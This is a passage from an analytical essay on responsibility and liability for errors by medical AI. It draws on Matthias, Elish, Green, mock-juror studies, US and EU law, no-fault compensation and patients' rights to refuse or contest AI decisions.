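The obvious way to close the gap is to have a pathologist check each diagnosis, with the power to reject it, so that a human is in control again. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote as "the trivial solution", because a clinic with such an expert wouldn't need the software.

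That may be true of a remote clinic, but a city hospital can have both pathologists and software. Matthias's own test of responsibility is whether a person knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. A pathologist at the hospital who examines the slide passes this test. One who signs 300 reports without opening them doesn't know the facts, so she isn't responsible for a misreading in the way that someone who read the slide carelessly would be. She may still be to blame for signing, and whoever gave her 300 reports may be to blame for doing so.

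The gap is also narrower than Matthias suggests. He was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while in use, whereas much medical software stays the same until its developer updates it. A developer who can't predict which patients the software will get wrong can still measure how often it is wrong, say for 2% of patients. Matthias objects that a statistic doesn't guarantee against error. But people blame a drug company for failing to test a drug or warn doctors, not for failing to guess which patient will have a rare reaction, and they can judge an AI developer in the same way.

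Some errors will still be nobody's fault, as has always been true in medicine. Patients sometimes die in surgery even though the surgeon did nothing wrong. Matthias himself points out that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

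At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But no gauge in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring computers and had little practice flying by hand. The official report listed several causes, but American headlines focused on the crew.

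Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't show how often people take the blame for a system's failure. She also describes a case where the operators weren't blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and by the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer.

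A doctor who signs an AI's report is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because her signature suggests that she could have caught the error, whether or not she could. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in writing, and she may be liable for the delay if the AI was right. A colleague who disagreed with her would put her in much the same position, but she could ask the colleague why.

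Suppose an AI was right the last 20 times, so a physician has learned to trust it. Then it makes a mistake, and she is the one who gets sued. Michelle Mello asks whether this is fair, in a conversation that Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

An AI that is wrong in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so 20 correct answers are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem. The physician can't learn much more from her own patients, but the developer and the hospital could have results from thousands. It would be unfair to blame her for not knowing an error rate that only they can measure. If she had the time and skill to read the scan but didn't look at it, though, she could fairly be blamed for that.

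### When oversight excuses a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. He argues that these policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests people can't do reliably. As a result, he says, the policies make flawed software look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it.

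One of his examples is the Detroit police department, which wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". But the chief himself had said the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies were responsible for using it at all.

Insurers can similarly advertise the speed of their software and, when a denial turns out to be wrong, point out that a doctor signed it. Green's argument applies most directly to Medicare's six-state pilot, because it is a government programme. Requiring a clinician to review every denial made the pilot easier to defend, but CMS still had to question patterns in the denials.

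Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before they use it. He also argues that if a court wouldn't allow software to score criminal defendants without human oversight, there is little evidence for allowing it with oversight. That rule would be too strong for medicine, because the Swedish breast screening trial supports using the software with a radiologist but not alone. Oversight can make a tool acceptable if somebody has tested the two together, which is the kind of evidence Green asks for.

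Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar criticism of medical AI in a *Lancet* viewpoint from June 2026, summarised in Pakenham-Walsh (2026), *Who's really in the loop?* They write that human oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They argue that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the AI, that a single reviewer can't detect some harms to particular groups, and that AI can spread existing inequalities on a huge scale. They want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software, and to give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

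Their point about groups has good support. Doctors who could overrule the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs corrected only a small part of its bias. But "symbolic" is too sweeping a description of all human review, because the radiologists who often rejected the software's blood clot flags were doing more than signing.

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also thinks regulators rely too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

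### What a reviewer needs in order to answer for a decision

In Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. A reviewer also needs information about the patient and enough competence to judge the case.

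The table applies these conditions to our patient's doctor and to an imaginary insurance reviewer who must decide 200 proposed denials in an eight-hour day.

| Condition | Doctor with one patient | Reviewer with 200 denials |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can question and examine her | Has the file, or only the software's summary |
| Time | 15 minutes, and can see her again | Less than two and a half minutes |
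| Competence | Knows chest pain, but may not be able to read a heart scan | May come from another specialty |
| Power to refuse | Can reject the AI's advice, but may have to justify it | Can approve the request, but managers may discourage it |

A doctor can answer for the treatment she and the patient choose. If she can't read a scan, she can't answer for the software's reading of it in the same way, and her signature on that reading adds little. The hospital should then either ask a radiologist to read the scan or tell the patient that software read it.

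A reviewer might be able to answer for 20 denials a day, but not for 200. The manager who assigned her 200 can answer for that decision, although his name isn't on any of the letters. Arizona's law requires her to exercise independent judgement but doesn't ensure that she has time for it. The Cigna doctors who signed PxDx denials in batches had almost no time to exercise theirs.

The reviewer also needs a record of what she saw. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes reviewers who concentrate on the complex cases and approve the rest as a batch. Knight compares their signatures to those of an autopen, a machine that signs letters. According to Knight, most insurers can show that somebody looked at a past decision, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation at the time. CureIS Healthcare, the vendor that produced the article, has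 an interest in this problem, and the article gives no figures on how reviewers behave. Still, without such a record, even a careful reviewer may be unable to explain a denial six months later.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting its advice did not similarly improve their view of the doctor.

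Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave participants a case in which a radiologist misses a bleed in the brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed too. Only a third did so when they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had spotted the bleed than if it had missed it.

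Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's second experiment, published in March 2026. All 282 participants were told that the AI had flagged the scan as abnormal but the radiologist had seen no bleed. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% when he had looked both before and after.

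The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The participants apparently gave him credit for forming his own opinion first. Defenders of human judgement would probably agree, but reading a scan twice takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged to the managed-care publication AJMC (2026). Judging from the trial by Everett and colleagues, it may not make the diagnosis more accurate either. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings without making its patients any safer.

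Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, because a lawyer can use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Patients then bear the discomfort and cost of extra tests. Radiologists who are afraid to override the AI will also correct fewer of its errors, so the threat of a lawsuit could weaken the human check.

These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. The participants read a short description of a case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury.

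### Who pays under current law

American courts mostly apply ordinary malpractice law to doctors who use AI. The patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor and that this caused the injury. Whether the doctor followed or rejected the AI's advice doesn't by itself determine whether she is liable. Courts have issued few rulings on medical AI, so lawyers still reason largely from cases about older software and devices.

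A human decision-maker can also protect the developer from liability. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on. That defence is harder to use when software deals with patients directly.

A person who signs a denial of coverage often faces little legal liability for it. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed the painkiller Vioxx, but his employer's health plan, run by Aetna, would pay for it only after he had tried cheaper drugs. He took one of those, had a severe reaction and went to hospital. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA, the federal law governing employee benefit plans, barred his negligence claim under Texas law. Patients in employers' plans can usually recover the benefit the plan should have paid for, but not damages for the harm the denial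 caused. So even if a state requires a doctor to sign each denial, these patients may be unable to get damages from either the doctor or the insurer.

In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Developers will be liable for injuries from defective software even if nobody was negligent. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

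### Developers, hospitals or a common fund

The case for making developers pay is strongest when AI acts alone. Michael Abràmoff, whose company makes the eye-screening software described earlier, and two co-authors argued in 2020 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors. Abràmoff's company carries malpractice insurance for this purpose. A developer can also correct a fault in every clinic at once, which no individual doctor can do.

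But a developer doesn't decide how many cases a reviewer gets. If hospitals and insurers had to pay for errors that their reviewers had no time to catch, they would have a reason to give reviewers more time. So it makes sense to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented, as the AMA's framework recommends, though courts might take years to work out the shares.

A no-fault fund would avoid much of that argument. New Zealand's public accident insurer compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment whether or not anyone was negligent, and in return they generally can't sue for damages. Suppose patients used an AI 10 million times a year and one use in 100,000 caused a serious injury, at an average cost of $500,000. A fee of $5 per use would cover all 100 injuries.

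Such a fund would still have to decide whether the AI or the disease had harmed the patient, which is often hard when the AI has missed a diagnosis. And if every developer paid the same fee, none would save money by making its software safer. The fund could fix this by charging more for software with a worse safety record.

None of these arrangements gives the patient reasons for her treatment. New Zealand handles that separately through its Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates complaints and can recommend an apology. If an AI had treated our patient without a doctor, the hospital could likewise appoint a doctor to meet her, explain what went wrong and apologise on the hospital's behalf. But that doctor couldn't give personal reasons for choosing the treatment, because the AI had chosen it.

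Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people in the United Kingdom, mostly patients and health professionals. One respondent wanted a paper trail of the reasoning behind each decision, and wanted every professional involved to answer questions in depth if something went wrong. Good records and a well-informed doctor could meet much of that request. But the same person didn't want "a computer to make decisions for me", and we can't estimate from 42 volunteers how many patients share that view.

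### The right to refuse or contest AI

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse to have AI diagnose them or plan their treatment. Their reasons are that physicians help patients work out what they want and act on it, that AI can be biased and opaque, and that patients may reasonably worry about how AI will affect health care and society.

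The third reason is unusual because it would let a patient refuse an AI that is better for her personally. That fits existing medical practice, which lets a competent adult turn down an operation for almost any reason. But unlike someone who turns down an operation, a patient who turns down AI still wants the care and is asking a doctor to do the work instead. If that takes an hour of a scarce specialist's time, other patients will wait longer.

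The law is unsettled on whether patients can refuse AI in their care. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in the United Kingdom can refuse treatment because they distrust the AI behind it, but may not be able to stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that EU patients' rights law contains no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions. A proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would add one, along with a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, by contrast, argues that AI doesn't call for a new model of informed consent.

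Even a clear legal right to refuse AI may be worth little in practice. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that refusal is meaningful only if the patient has a reasonable alternative without AI. A rural clinic that has lost its doctors might not have one.

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm also defend a right to contest a diagnosis. Patients would need to know what data the AI used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the AI and the clinicians. The 67-year-old might need to find out whether the software does worse for women of her age, how often it misses narrowed arteries, and whether her doctor looked at the scan herself. Ploug and Holm consider this less demanding than some proposals to make AI explainable, because the patient doesn't need to understand how the software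 works internally.

A right to contest decisions requires far fewer doctors than a rule that a human must decide every case. If 2% of patients objected, a doctor would have to reconsider 20 cases in every 1,000. Each of those patients would get an answer from a doctor who had thought about her case and could give reasons for the decision.

But patients can't contest a decision if they don't know that AI was involved, and a respondent to Smith and Ives's survey suspected that most don't. The low rate of insurance appeals also suggests that few people would use a right to contest decisions. A patient whose claim is denied at least knows it, but if software wrongly read our patient's scan as normal, she would have no reason to object until she fell ill. Random rechecks of cleared scans would protect her better, although they would catch the error only if her scan was in the sample.
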